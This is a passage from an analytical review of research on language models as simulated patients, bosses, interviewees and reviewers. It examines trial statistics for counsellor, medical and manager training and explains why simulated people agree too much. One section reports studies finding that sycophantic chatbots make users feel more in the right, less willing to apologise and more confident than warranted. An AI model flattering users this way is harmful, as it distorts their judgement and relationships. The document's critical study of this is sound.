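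ICML, another machine-learning conference, offered feedback while authors could still revise their papers. In January 2026, before the submission deadline, Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave private feedback on about 4,500 papers, usually within half an hour. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report the results in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*. Of 869 survey respondents, 73% rated the feedback as very or mostly helpful and 92% would use the tool again. Many also acted on the feedback, which is better evidence of its value than the ratings. Of those with experimental results, 31% ran new experiments, and 35% of those with theory said the tool had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix.

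Google researchers and the conference's chairs wrote this report, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to answer. The report also gives no acceptance figures. People rarely spend an hour fixing a proof they think is fine, so the tool probably improved some papers, but we don't know whether the reviewers noticed. ICML could find out next time by randomly choosing which interested authors get the tool, then comparing the two groups' acceptance rates.

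### What a favourable review tells the author

In Zhu and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini gave scores above 5 to 98% of accepted posters and 96% of rejected papers, although in the human ratings a score of 5 separated most accepted posters from most rejected papers. If a conference accepts 30% of papers like the author's, a GPT-5-mini score above 5 raises the chance of acceptance only to 0.30 × 0.98 / (0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.96), or about 30.4%.

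A more accurate model gives the author more information. In a validation test by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 predicted 80 out of 100 decisions correctly. If it was equally accurate for accepted and rejected papers, a favourable verdict would raise the chance of acceptance from 30% to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. This estimate is probably too high, because the test included only papers with clearly high or clearly low human scores, and an author who is unsure about a draft is more likely to have one in between. The decisions may also have been in the model's training data.

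Authors can do some of this checking themselves. They could give the same model and prompt ten or twenty recent papers from their field that they know were accepted or rejected, preferably from after the model's training cutoff, and compare the scores with their own draft's. If the draft gets an 8 but the rejected papers do too, the score is little evidence that the draft will be accepted.

It's riskier to keep revising until the score goes up. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that repeated reviews of the same paper by GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 4.6 typically varied by about half a point, so two single scores can easily differ by 0.7 with no change to the paper (√2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.7). Li and colleagues report that revising low-scoring human papers in response to machine reviews raised their scores by about 0.3. Some of that increase would have happened without the revisions, because they had picked papers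 that scored badly the first time. The revisions resolved 81 of the 174 complaints that rewriting could address, but no human reviewers scored the new versions.

An author who gets a review from a language model should mostly ignore the praise and check the criticism. Whatever the model's bias, the author can usually find out before the deadline whether a specific complaint is right, such as a missing comparison or a step in a proof that doesn't follow. A colleague in the field is still the better person to ask whether the idea is new or important enough.

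## Trainee counsellors practising on simulated patients

Trainee counsellors use simulated patients to get better at talking to real people, whereas the simulated audiences in earlier sections were used to predict how real people would react. A simulated patient can help trainees even if it doesn't predict what any particular patient would say, as long as the skills they learn carry over to real conversations. Counselling courses already use role-play with fellow students or actors, but this takes up a lot of other people's time. Trainees can practise with a simulated patient whenever they like.

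### The CARE trial

*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a training system called CARE with 94 novices in the US and UK. Most had studied or were studying psychology, social work, nursing or counselling, and all had less than a year of counselling experience. In one 75-minute online session, each took a five-minute tutorial on basic skills, chatted by text with one simulated patient for ten minutes, practised with another for 20 minutes, and chatted with a third for ten. The researchers randomly assigned about half to practise without feedback. The others could read AI feedback on each practice message.

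GPT-4o played the patients, using prompts that experienced counsellors helped write. The first patient was a 35-year-old man who felt abandoned after the holidays. The practice patient was a veteran in court-ordered therapy, and the last was Jane, a young woman with low mood. All three prompts included instructions to write one to three sentences at a time, show little insight into the patient's problems, and react to suggestions with doubt or hesitation, but none covered how to react to empathy.

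The feedback came from a smaller model trained on experts' comments on counselling chats. The feedback pointed out strengths and weaknesses in a trainee's message, explained what the trainee should aim for and offered an alternative. For example, when one trainee asked the patient whether his parents had seen his efforts, the feedback suggested asking the patient to say more about how he had been trying to show them.

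To measure trainees' skills, the researchers trained programs to label each message, then compared each trainee's first and last chats. They measured the share of messages with strong empathy, questions or reflections (repeating back what the patient has said), and the share with suggestions that needed improvement. The empathy program's labels matched experts' labels on 81% of messages, about as often as the experts agreed with one another (79%).

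### Less empathy after practice alone

The table shows how these shares changed, in percentage points. The figures in brackets are Cohen's d, the change divided by how much it varied between trainees. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Gap between groups (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 (−0.52) | +5.4 (0.23) | 0.72 |
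| Strong reflections | +1.4 (0.18) | +3.7 (0.32) | 0.20 |
| Strong questions | +2.4 (0.12) | +6.6 (0.36) | 0.22 |
| Suggestions needing improvement | −5.9 (−0.39) | −5.5 (−0.28) | 0.02 |

Trainees who practised alone became less empathetic. The drop of 9.6 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to only one or two fewer strongly empathetic messages in a ten-minute chat, since the experts labelled 370 messages from ten trainees, or 37 each.

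The feedback group's gains in questions and reflections are less certain. The researchers planned 21 comparisons, and with that many, a few will look significant by chance. They corrected for this in their results on confidence, where a gain with a p-value of 0.021 was not significant after the correction. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect.) The gains in questions (p = 0.018) and reflections (p = 0.034) wouldn't be significant after the same correction either, but the difference in empathy between the groups easily would be.

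However, the feedback model and the scoring programs were trained on the same expert comments, so trainees who followed the feedback were moving towards the standard used to score them. This is fine if the standard is right, but not everyone thought it was. One participant with experience of addiction cases found the emphasis on empathy "a little scary" for a patient with a drug problem and young children, and would have called child protection services.

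The two groups also drew different lessons from the session. After the last chat, 48% of those who had practised without feedback listed making suggestions among the things they had done well, compared with 14% of those who had received feedback. One participant in the group without feedback explained, "I do not want to leave them with nothing." That group gave fewer poor suggestions than before, but many in it still saw solving the patient's problem as the point of the conversation.

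### Confidence and performance

Trainees rated their confidence from 0 to 7 after the first and last chats. Those who had practised alone became more confident in listening, reflecting feelings and asking open questions, by 0.36 points (d = 0.44), even though their empathy had declined. Confidence rose by only 0.13 points among those who had received feedback, which could easily be due to chance.

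Louie and colleagues also ranked all the trainees by confidence and by performance, then compared the rankings. The practice-alone group went from 11.6 percentile points underconfident to 5.7 points overconfident. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish that feedback prevents overconfidence.

The weakest trainees overestimated themselves the most, which the researchers interpret as the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of unskilled people to misjudge their own ability. But the same pattern would appear if trainees rated themselves at random, because the weakest quarter would average around the 12th percentile in performance and the 50th in confidence. Under either explanation, trainees' confidence is a poor guide to what they have learned.

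### What a partner's reactions can teach

Louie and colleagues think trainees learned from how the simulated patients reacted. In their view, trainees made fewer bad suggestions because the patients resisted suggestions, and trainees who had no feedback gradually stopped showing empathy because the patients reacted no differently when they showed it.

A simple model of learning shows how this could happen. Suppose a trainee can give either an empathetic reply or a dismissive one, and judges each by how much the patient then opens up, on a scale from 0 to 10. She expects a 5 from both at first. After each try, she moves her estimate for that kind of reply halfway towards the result:

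new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (result − old estimate)

The table shows her estimates after three tries of each reply with four different patients.

| Patient | Result of empathy | Result of dismissal | Estimate for empathy | Estimate for dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always warm | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Always cold | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Friendly but responsive | 9 | 5 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| Reserved but responsive | 5 | 1 | 5.0 | 1.5 |

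The trainee gets no reason to prefer empathy from a patient who is always warm, which leaves her thinking that she is good at this, or from one who is always cold, which discourages her. The two responsive patients teach her the same preference, although one is much less friendly than the other. Her preference depends on the difference between the patient's reactions, as with the scores of the charity's drafts. For the same reason, simulated customers who rarely refuse would be poor practice for salespeople, and an opponent who accepts every offer would be poor practice for a negotiation.

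This explains why empathy might fail to improve, but not why it would decline. To explain a decline, we can assume that an empathetic reply takes extra thought and typing, for which the trainee subtracts one point. With the patient who is always warm, an empathetic reply is then worth 7.5 to her and a dismissive one 8.5, so she will drift towards being dismissive. With the friendly but responsive patient, the empathetic reply is still worth more, at 7.5 against 5.0.

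Trainees can learn from feedback that a reply was dismissive, even when the patient didn't seem to mind. Real trainees also know from the tutorial and ordinary life that empathy matters, so they depend less on the patient's reactions than the trainee in this example.

### Were the patients' reactions the cause?

Some of the trial's results fit this explanation well. Trainees reduced their poor suggestions about equally with and without feedback, as we would expect if the patients' resistance was enough to discourage such suggestions. Feedback made by far the most difference to trainees' empathy, which the prompts didn't tell the patients to react to.

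But the prompts didn't tell the patients to react better to strong reflections or questions than to weak ones either, and practice alone didn't reduce those skills. Feedback made only a small difference to them. GPT-4o may also have responded warmly to empathy without being told to. Louie and colleagues don't report comparing the patients' replies to empathetic messages with their replies to other messages, though they have the transcripts they would need to do so.

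Another explanation they offer is that the last patient, Jane, was less forthcoming. The model was prompted to make her reluctant to open up, so trainees may have spent their messages trying to get information out of her. Everyone met the patients in the same order, so we can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of Jane. If she reduced everyone's empathy by ten points, practice alone did no harm and feedback raised empathy by 15 points. If she made no difference, practice alone was harmful and feedback raised empathy by only five points. Randomizing the order of the patients would have helped settle this. The gap between the groups doesn't have this problem, because both talked to Jane.

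So the trial is good evidence that feedback made trainees more empathetic than practice alone would have, at least with simulated patients. It is much weaker evidence that practice alone makes people worse, and it doesn't test the proposed mechanism directly.

The trial also had no human patients, so we can't know from it whether practice with people would have gone better. The trainees knew they were talking to a program, and some may have stopped bothering to comfort it for that reason. Human partners don't always react in ways that teach the right lesson either. One participant complained that the simulated patient refused every idea, when most real people would eventually say "that's a really good idea" just to end the discussion. If that is right, a polite patient could lead a trainee to keep giving bad advice.

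### Lend an Ear

*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial with better results. Its 968 participants were ordinary American adults rather than trainee counsellors. On a platform called Lend an Ear, each had three short text conversations in which GPT-4o played someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job or a parent.

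The researchers randomly assigned people to four conditions, which differed in what happened between the conversations. GPT-4o then scored each conversation on three good behaviours (encouraging the other person to say more, validating their feelings and showing understanding) and three bad ones (giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing feelings). The overall score is the good ratings minus the bad ones and ranges from −12 to 12.

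| Between conversations | Effect on overall score, in standard deviations | Clearly improved | Clearly got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | comparison group | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Two short videos | 0.55 | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% | 0.4% |
| Videos and AI coach | 1.26 | 26.3% | 0.4% |

"Clearly" means by more than the usual random variation in a person's scores would explain. One standard deviation is about 2.9 points.

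Despite the paper's title, the comparison group, which practised without coaching or videos, showed no measurable improvement on any of the six behaviours. Adding coaching or videos led to improvement, but since nobody received either without practising, we don't know how much the practice contributed. The two videos last 92 seconds in total, yet they produced more than half of the coach's effect. Much of the benefit may come from simply telling people to listen and not give advice.

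Practice alone did no harm here either. Lend an Ear randomized the order of the scenarios, so an unusually difficult last partner couldn't lower everyone's final scores. This makes it more plausible that Jane caused some of the decline in the CARE trial, though the trials differed in many other ways, including who took part and how long they practised.

The partners' reactions may also explain why practice alone reduced poor suggestions in the CARE trial but not unsolicited advice in Lend an Ear. In one conversation that Kumar and colleagues published, the partner has just learned that her mother has cancer, and the participant replies that their own mother had the same diagnosis last year. The partner expresses sympathy and asks how they coped. The participant later tells her to take a leave of absence, and she says it might be a good idea. She therefore rewards two of the habits that the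 coach was trying to correct. In other sample conversations the partner politely turns advice down, but this example fits the idea that people keep giving advice unless their partner resists it.

GPT-4o played the partner, coached the participants and scored the results, using the same principles for coaching and scoring. The researchers therefore checked the scores by having 150 people read pairs of conversations and choose the one that would make someone feel more heard. These readers chose the higher-scoring conversation 73% of the time when the scores differed by five points and 93% of the time when they differed by ten.

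Kumar and colleagues conclude that an observer would prefer a coached participant's later conversation about two-thirds of the time. This seems a little high, because the curve they fitted to people's choices gives 65% for a gap of five points, and the coach's average effect was 2.9 points, which would put the figure closer to 60%. That is still a worthwhile improvement after 20 minutes. But the raters read conversations with a simulated partner, and nobody tested whether a real person in trouble felt more heard.

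Self-ratings were no more useful than in the CARE trial. After 87% of conversations, participants said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while GPT-4o rated them as having done so effectively in only 9%. The participants' ratings were almost unrelated to their scores.

Learning from a language model could also make people sound alike. One CARE trainee feared becoming an "off the shelf counselor". Lend an Ear found little sign of this. People who had only the coach used one of its recommended phrases in full in 1.3% of conversations, and their messages remained about as varied as those of people without coaching. Messages from people who also watched the videos became slightly more alike by the third conversation.

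### Doctors and therapists in training

In *Training Empathetic Communication Skills in Medical Students With a Role-Prompted GPT-4o Chatbot* (Müller, 2026), students at Charité, a university hospital in Berlin, rated how well prepared they felt before and after a single practice conversation. GPT-4o played one of four patients, including a heavy smoker about to learn that he had lung cancer, and then gave the student feedback. Among the 162 students who completed the study, the average rating rose from 5.89 to 6.83 out of 10 (d = 0.58).

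The study had no comparison group, and neither patients nor independent observers judged the students' skills. Another 39 students never gave a final rating, and some may have left because they found the exercise unhelpful. The students with the lowest initial ratings gained the most, but very low ratings tend to rise when measured again anyway. Since confidence also rose among the CARE trainees whose empathy declined, we can't tell from the Charité result whether the students became better at talking to patients.

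The students may not have learned much about this from the feedback either. It included a grade from 0 to 100%, and the average was 83% with a standard deviation of only five points. Nearly all the students may have done equally well. If they didn't, the grades, like a patient who is always warm, did little to distinguish better work from worse. Students who found the feedback more useful didn't gain noticeably more confidence from it.

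Training over a longer period might work better. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 doctoral students for five weeks of a psychotherapy course. The students practised by voice with simulated patients as often as they liked, for a total of 171 sessions. After each session, the software randomly chose one of four ways to review it, with or without AI feedback, and with questions about either the whole session or particular replies. Because the trial only compared ways of reviewing sessions, it can't show whether practising was better than not practising.

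Students rated the sessions most useful when they got feedback and had to compare the AI's suggestions with their own replies. Those sessions averaged 5.90 out of 7, compared with 4.61 when students had no feedback and reflected on the whole session. But students rated only 91 of the 171 sessions, and a software fault affected 48% of the times they should have seen questions about the whole session.

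Programs like those in the CARE trial scored the students' skills in their next conversation, also with a simulated patient. None of the four skills improved after any kind of review. After the most popular kind, the share of strong questions fell by about 13 percentage points (plausible range 1 to 25).

The researchers suggest that students were trying out techniques that the programs don't measure. This is plausible, because the course covered more advanced skills than the basic ones being scored, and 15 of the 25 students wanted more varied criteria. The result could also be due to chance, since it was one of a dozen comparisons. But it is another case where trainees' opinions of their training didn't match their skill scores.

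Seventeen of the students also wished that the patient could tell them how they had made it feel. The CARE trainees lacked this kind of information when they practised alone. Some of the course's patients may already have provided a little of it. The prompt for Katrina, who had suicidal thoughts, told the model to open up gradually if the therapist showed empathy and patience. Researchers could test the learning explanation by having some trainees practise with Katrina and others with the same patient without that instruction, then comparing how much empathy each group showed a new patient.

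None of the four trials tested trainees in conversation with a person afterwards, so we don't know whether any of the improvements would carry over to real patients. Future trials should preferably include such a test. Medical schools could run one fairly cheaply, because many already examine students with actors who play patients. A school could give a randomly chosen half of its students access to the simulator before the exam, then have everyone scored by examiners who don't know which students used it.

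## Rehearsing negotiations, conflicts and interviews

People can also practise with a simulated boss before asking for a raise, a simulated colleague before an argument, or simulated interviewees before a research project. *Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, trained Americans to handle conflict and then tested each of them in an argument with a real person. The counselling trials included no such test, and neither did four later studies of negotiation, interviewing, group discussion and management. In three of those four, users complained that their simulated partners were too easy.

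### An opponent who gives in for the right reasons

The training in *Rehearsal* uses a theory that sorts what people say in a conflict. Threats ("power") tend to provoke more threats, and appeals to rules or fairness ("rights") can also make things worse, so people should mostly talk about what each side needs ("interests").

GPT-4 gave in too quickly when it simply played the other side, even if the user had offered nothing. Shaikh and colleagues split the task into steps. The model first picks the strategy the opponent would use next, then estimates how close the two sides are to a resolution, and then writes a message. A version that made the estimate but didn't pick a strategy hardly ever gave in, however reasonable the user was. The full version gave in only after several cooperative messages.

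Two evaluators ranked replies from four versions of a practice partner without knowing which version wrote which reply. They ranked plain GPT-4 about as highly as the full version in the first three turns of a conversation, but usually near the bottom in the last three. Someone who tries a practice partner for only a minute or two may therefore not notice that it is too agreeable.

All 40 participants in the trial watched a four-minute video about the theory and could consult a written summary. Half also practised on three simulated conflicts, with feedback on their messages and suggested alternatives. Everyone then argued about an unfamiliar conflict by text with one of the researchers, who didn't know which participants had practised. Each side sent ten messages. The table shows how often the average participant used the main strategies.

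| | Video only | Video and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Proposals for a solution | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Threats | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Appeals to rules or fairness | 0.5 | about 0 |

Shaikh and colleagues compared eight strategies. The increases in interests and proposals remain significant after a strict correction for that many comparisons, but the declines in threats (p = 0.028) and in appeals to rules (p = 0.043) do not. The paper's figure of a 67% reduction in competitive strategies is therefore less certain than the doubling of cooperative ones.

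This is still better evidence than a test on another simulation, but the researcher who played the opponent followed a rough script, starting out hostile, retaliating against threats and giving in when the participant kept cooperating. The simulated opponents behaved in roughly the same way, whereas a real colleague may stay angry whatever anyone says. The study also counted the types of message participants sent, not the conflicts they resolved, and it tested them straight after training. Because those who practised also received feedback, we can't tell how much they learned from the opponent's reactions.

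Practice seems to have helped people apply the theory more than remember it. Those who practised scored 13.8 out of 20 on a quiz about the theory and the others scored 11.3, a difference that could be due to chance. One participant who had only watched the video said the strategies were easy to read about but "a lot harder to implement and stick to". Wanting to cooperate also mattered. One participant who had practised but still rarely cooperated said the other person had been rude from the start and added, "I did not want them to get their way."

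After the argument, both groups rated themselves as less cooperative than they had before the training. The group that had practised reported being more forceful than the other group did, although it had made fewer threats. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that these participants had become better at noticing their own forcefulness. Whatever the reason, their self-ratings, like the counsellors', were a poor guide to how they had behaved.

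### Asking the boss for a raise

*Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested Trucey, an AI coach that runs on GPT-4.1. Trucey asks about the user's boss, gives advice based on negotiation theory and then plays the boss. The researchers randomly assigned 134 people to Trucey, 66 to ordinary ChatGPT and 67 to a handbook covering the same theory. Everyone prepared to ask for a raise, a promotion or time off, and answered questions before and after preparing.

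| Average change | Trucey | ChatGPT | Handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negotiating (5-point scale) | −0.19 | +0.14 | −0.10 |
| Willingness to start a negotiation (5-point scale) | +0.26 | +0.36 | +0.31 |
| Sense of empowerment at work | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.26 |

Duddu and colleagues describe Trucey's advantage over ChatGPT in reducing fear as significant, but their test gives a p-value of about 0.07, so it could be due to chance. Trucey's advantage over the handbook was negligible. The handbook's advantage in empowerment is more reliable. In interviews, people said they liked having everything in front of them in the handbook, while the chatbots gave advice in pieces. Nobody in the study went on to negotiate, so it can't show which kind of preparation gets people a raise.

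The researchers also interviewed 15 other people. Five accepted the idea of rehearsing with a program but found Trucey too agreeable and asked for "stricter pushbacks". One said, "I want Trucey to be like you cannot say no to me." Duddu and colleagues had set up the simulated boss to be mean and resistant, but the instruction was apparently not enough, as with the simulated customers who were told to be difficult.

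Six others rejected rehearsal altogether. One said that people may panic or freeze in the real conversation, and that practising with a program can't prepare them for that. A tougher simulated boss might not satisfy this group, because they objected that the situation wasn't real.

### Interviewees who answer everything

Simulated interviewees can make rehearsal too easy by answering too fully or using language that is too advanced. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 21 researchers try out their own interview plans on participants simulated by GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Nine said the simulation made interviewing too easy or lacked realistic difficulty. One hardly wanted to ask any follow-up questions because the answers already "covered everything", whereas real people reveal things bit by bit. A researcher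 who interviews deaf people said the language was too advanced to give her practice at rephrasing.

These answers can also hide bad questions. If an interviewer asks something vague, a real person may misunderstand it or give a short, unhelpful reply, and the interviewer learns to ask it differently. The interviewer doesn't learn this if a model infers what they meant and answers in full. Making simulated people more hesitant can also go wrong. One that was instructed to be hesitant began every answer with "um".

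The rehearsal was still useful for planning. Seventeen researchers revised their plans. One noticed that no simulated interviewee had mentioned accountability and added a question about who is responsible for an AI agent's behaviour. Another, who normally plays the interviewee when she trains students, said the program would free her to watch them and give feedback.

Changes in the researchers' ratings of their plans often didn't match the revisions they had made. Zhang and colleagues made 168 comparisons between ratings and revisions, covering eight aspects of each plan, such as its depth and its target population. In 70 of them, the rating changed although the plan contained no matching revision. Some researchers may have become more confident in a plan that was already good. Since nobody used the revised plans in real interviews, we don't know whether the revisions improved them.

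### Leading a group discussion

In *FaciliTrain*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a program for people learning to lead group discussions. Users listen to three simulated people talking, then respond aloud using a technique such as inviting a quiet member to speak or connecting two people's points. The researchers improved the program after a first round with 12 people, then randomly assigned 12 others to practise with or without AI feedback.

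Neither group rated its skills significantly higher afterwards, and both used the techniques about equally accurately in a final discussion with simulated people. However, with six people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, of more than one and a half standard deviations, and Jiang and colleagues rightly call the result inconclusive. The study also reveals little about whether the partners were too easy, because both groups practised with the same ones. One participant did complain, "This is how ChatGPT talks," and eight of the 12 found the simulated speakers too uniform.

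People who received feedback became less comfortable with leading discussions (from 4.33 to about 3.7), while the others became more comfortable (from 3.00 to about 3.3). Feedback may have made people notice their mistakes. But the change may also partly reflect how chance divided a very small sample, since the feedback group started out much more comfortable. Almost everyone preferred having feedback, including those who had practised without it.

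### Building in resistance

If telling a model to be difficult isn't enough, a separate program can control how the conversation develops. Cross, Santos and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *ConvoDojo* to train managers for difficult conversations with employees. They compare their simulated employee to a sparring partner, who resists to help the other person improve. The resistance should have a reason behind it and be at a level that suits the learner.

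The program divides each conversation into four stages: opening, presenting the issue, dialogue and resolution. The current stage determines the language model's instructions and how the simulated employee may behave. The model then writes the employee's next message, based on the scenario and both sides' recent messages, and labels signs of emotion or escalation. A model also scores the manager's messages against a published method for difficult conversations. If tension rises, the program tries to calm the conversation, for example by prompting for clarification. This may keep beginners from giving up, but it could also remove some of the difficulty that managers came to practise handling.

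Cross and colleagues tested the program on 145 American managers. Each manager talked first to Jordan, who kept arriving late, and then to Grace, who had been hostile to a colleague. In the first conversation, one group only practised, another also received feedback at the end, and a third read tips beforehand and received feedback at the end. In the second conversation, everyone used the full program.

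Scores rose from the first conversation, with Jordan, to the second, with Grace. But Grace may have been easier to handle well, and two of the three groups first saw the tips between the two conversations. The group that had the full program throughout did better with Grace than the group that had only practised (p = 0.030), which is modest evidence that tips and feedback help. A model scored both conversations, and a technical fault left scores for only 113 managers.

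None of this shows that resistance helps, because all three groups talked to the same kind of simulated employee. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their controlled employee with one that relied on a prompt alone. Many managers still found the employees too agreeable, and one called them "more reasonable and thoughtful than those I sometimes deal with". The blind rankings in *Rehearsal* are better evidence that such controls can make an opponent more realistic, but that study also didn't test whether people learn more from a more realistic opponent.

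For interviews, Zhang and colleagues propose simulated interviewees that sometimes give vague answers, misunderstand a term or interpret a question in an unexpected way. This might work better than making them generally hesitant, because each difficulty would give the interviewer a particular problem to solve.

### What agreeable chatbots do to judgement

A partner who is too easy on the user might do harm as well as waste their time. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when people take their disputes to an agreeable chatbot, in three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which most Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done.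 In the third, 800 people discussed a real past conflict with a supportive or critical chatbot.

In this third experiment, people who talked to the supportive chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The effects were larger for the imagined disputes. Cheng and colleagues also found that 50% of participants' letters to the other person contained an apology or admission of fault after supportive replies, compared with 75% after critical ones.

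These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the differences may arise partly because criticism made people more apologetic, not only because support made them less so. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as support, which makes a neutral comparison hard to design.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments by Rathje and colleagues, with 1,083, 1,019 and 1,183 participants. A control group chatted about dogs and cats while others discussed politics. Agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits. Views became less extreme and less certain when chatbots questioned them. In the third experiment, the effect on views came mainly from facts that favoured one side, while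 validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

Both sets of experiments tested advice and discussion, so applying them to rehearsal is an inference. A manager whose simulated employee quickly accepts every criticism could plausibly go into the real meeting too sure of her case. Cheng and colleagues found that supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be why people became less willing to apologise. But in a rehearsal, the program plays the other person, so even an agreeable one might explain how that person sees things. A manager could learn something useful from a simulated employee who calmly says why he is late.

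People also seem to want different things from advice and from rehearsal. Those who received supportive advice trusted it more and were more willing to seek it again, and Rathje's participants thought agreeable chatbots were unbiased. People rehearsing often asked for more resistance. They may notice excessive agreement more easily when they expect opposition, but those who ask for a tougher partner might not choose to practise with one regularly.

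### Gentle partners or realistic ones

Many people avoid difficult conversations, which is a good argument for gentle practice partners. In the *ConvoDojo* study, 53% of managers said they would pay to avoid a single conversation with a rude employee, and 10% would pay $50 or more. After practising, they were willing to do about five minutes less paperwork to avoid one, and their confidence rose slightly, even though many had found the simulated employees too agreeable. The study had no control group, so their answers might have changed without practice. Still, an easy first conversation may be what a manager needs if her main problem is getting started.

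A gentle partner may also lead people to practise more. For example, a user who learned three units of skill per session from a harsh partner but quit after two sessions would gain six units. If she learned only two units per session from a gentle partner but stayed for five sessions, she would gain ten. Cross and colleagues also warn that an intense simulation can overwhelm beginners, who are still working to remember the method.

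The case for realistic partners is that some skills can't be practised without resistance. Managers named handling defensiveness as one of the hardest parts of these conversations, and an employee who is never defensive gives them no practice at it. Human role-play doesn't always provide that practice either. Duddu and colleagues point out that friends and coworkers often avoid being harsh to protect the relationship, so a program could offer resistance that people find hard to give.

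The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a partner can be friendly and still give in only to good arguments, like the responsive patient in the counselling example. A beginner could start with a friendly employee who accepts the new rule after one good explanation, and later face a curt one who needs three explanations. Neither would give in to threats. An employee who gives in to everything is harder to justify, except perhaps for a nervous user's first attempt.

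### A trial that would decide

None of these studies randomly assigned people to practise with an agreeable or a resistant partner and then tested them with a human. A trial could recruit managers who have a difficult conversation coming up and assign each to one of three groups. The first would practise with a kind employee who soon gives in whatever the manager says, and the second with a calibrated one who gives in only to good arguments and fair proposals. Both groups would get the same scenarios, tips and feedback, and could practise as often as they liked for two weeks. The third group would only read a handbook, because Trucey did not clearly outperform one.

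Each manager would then have a conversation with an actor who doesn't know which group the manager was in. The actor shouldn't follow the same rules as the calibrated employee, or the managers who practised with that employee would have an unfair advantage. The actor and independent observers would score the conversation. A month later, the researchers would ask whether the manager had held the real conversation and, if possible, ask the employee about it. The analysis should include everyone assigned to a group, even those who stopped practising, because a calibrated partner might look better than it is if it makes nervous managers quit.

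This would take far more people than *Rehearsal* did. Its groups differed in interests by about 1.2 standard deviations, but it compared practice with no practice. If the difference between two kinds of partner is a third as large, or 0.4, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.4² = 98 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. If managers who practised with the kind employee were more likely to hold the real conversation but handled it worse, trainers could start people with the kind version and switch them to the calibrated one once they stop putting the conversation off.

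## Why simulated people agree too much and differ too little

Simulated people tend to be too positive and too similar to one another. These are separate errors, since a crowd can be uniformly hostile, and they may have separate causes. Researchers mainly attribute them to the training that turns a model into an assistant, the lack of text from people who say nothing, models' tendency to give the most typical answer, and personas that models write themselves. Most studies observe an error and infer its cause, but the better evidence comes from studies that changed the suspected cause and checked whether the error changed.

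### Training an assistant

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of helpful replies and on people's judgements about which of two replies is better. If the raters like politeness and enthusiasm, the model learns to produce more of both.

This training can narrow a model's answers even when the raters are fair. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes a standard version in which an answer's probability after training is proportional to its probability before training multiplied by the share of raters who prefer it. Suppose a base model answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, and 80% of raters also prefer "yes". The trained model will answer "yes" 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 94% of the time. The minority answer falls from 20% to 6%, even though 20% of raters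 still prefer it. Raters may add to the effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that they tend to prefer the reply that was already more probable under a base model, even when both replies are equally correct.

The largest test of what this training does to simulations comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*. They had 45 models predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets, which cover moral dilemmas, economic choices, personality questionnaires and opinion surveys, with participants from more than 130 countries. The score is

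S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)),

where P is the real distribution of answers, Q is the model's prediction and U is an even split between the options. TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In practice, the researchers divide by the average of TVD(P, U) over a whole dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that does no better than an even split scores 0.

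The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models generally did better, and each doubling in size added roughly the same number of points. Extra reasoning made little difference.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and later benchmarks use different tasks, so their scores aren't comparable, but they don't suggest that the problem has gone away. In *HouseholdBench* (2026), which covers households' economic behaviour and beliefs, Claude Fable 5.1 came close to a conventional statistical program, but no language model beat it overall. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), twelve models had average scores between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or bigger models weren't reliably better. Those scores are hard to interpret because, in the tests of behaviour, the score rises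 with the size of the simulated effect. If an intervention raised some behaviour from 50% to 70% among people, a simulation that reproduced this exactly would score only 54. A simulation would score above 95 only if the behaviour were at least 63 times as common with the intervention as without it, so the formula gives higher scores when simulated people all react in the same way.

### Consensus and disagreement

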